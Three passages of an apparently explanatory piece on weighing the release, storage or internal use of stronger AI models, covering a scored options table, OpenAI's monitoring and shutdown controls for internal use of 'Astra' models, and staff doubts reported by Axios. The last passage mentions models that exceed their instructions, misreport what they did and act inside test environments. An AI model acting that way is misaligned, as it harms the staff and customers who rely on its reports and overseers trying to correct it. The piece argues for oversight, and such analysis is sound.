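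Suppose the invented release table also included internal use, with scores of 0 for benefit to users, 90 for safety from misuse, 40 for safety from misaligned behaviour and 40 for evidence from monitored use. With the original weights, its total would be 37, compared with 45 for storing the model and 58 for limited release. A company that still prefers internal use to storage must be counting something outside the table, probably faster research. It should add a column for that benefit so that others can see how much extra risk it is accepting in return.

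OpenAI now applies a separate standard to decisions about internal use. It requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them, and restricts that use at first. It encrypts saved copies of the models and monitors all internal work in which they use tools, with people on call who can stop it. These measures address the weaknesses that the Hugging Face incident exposed, but some depend on monitoring a model's reasoning, which became harder with Astra.

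In November, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether the companies could safely release their stronger internal models. Those doubts are a good reason to withhold the models, but some also apply to internal use. If a model exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done, employees who delegate work to it face the same problem as customers. Further training also carries this risk, because a model may act in test environments while its developer tries to repair it. A developer that withholds a model for this kind of behaviour should decide separately whether staff may keep running it, and shut it down if it also fails the standard for internal use.
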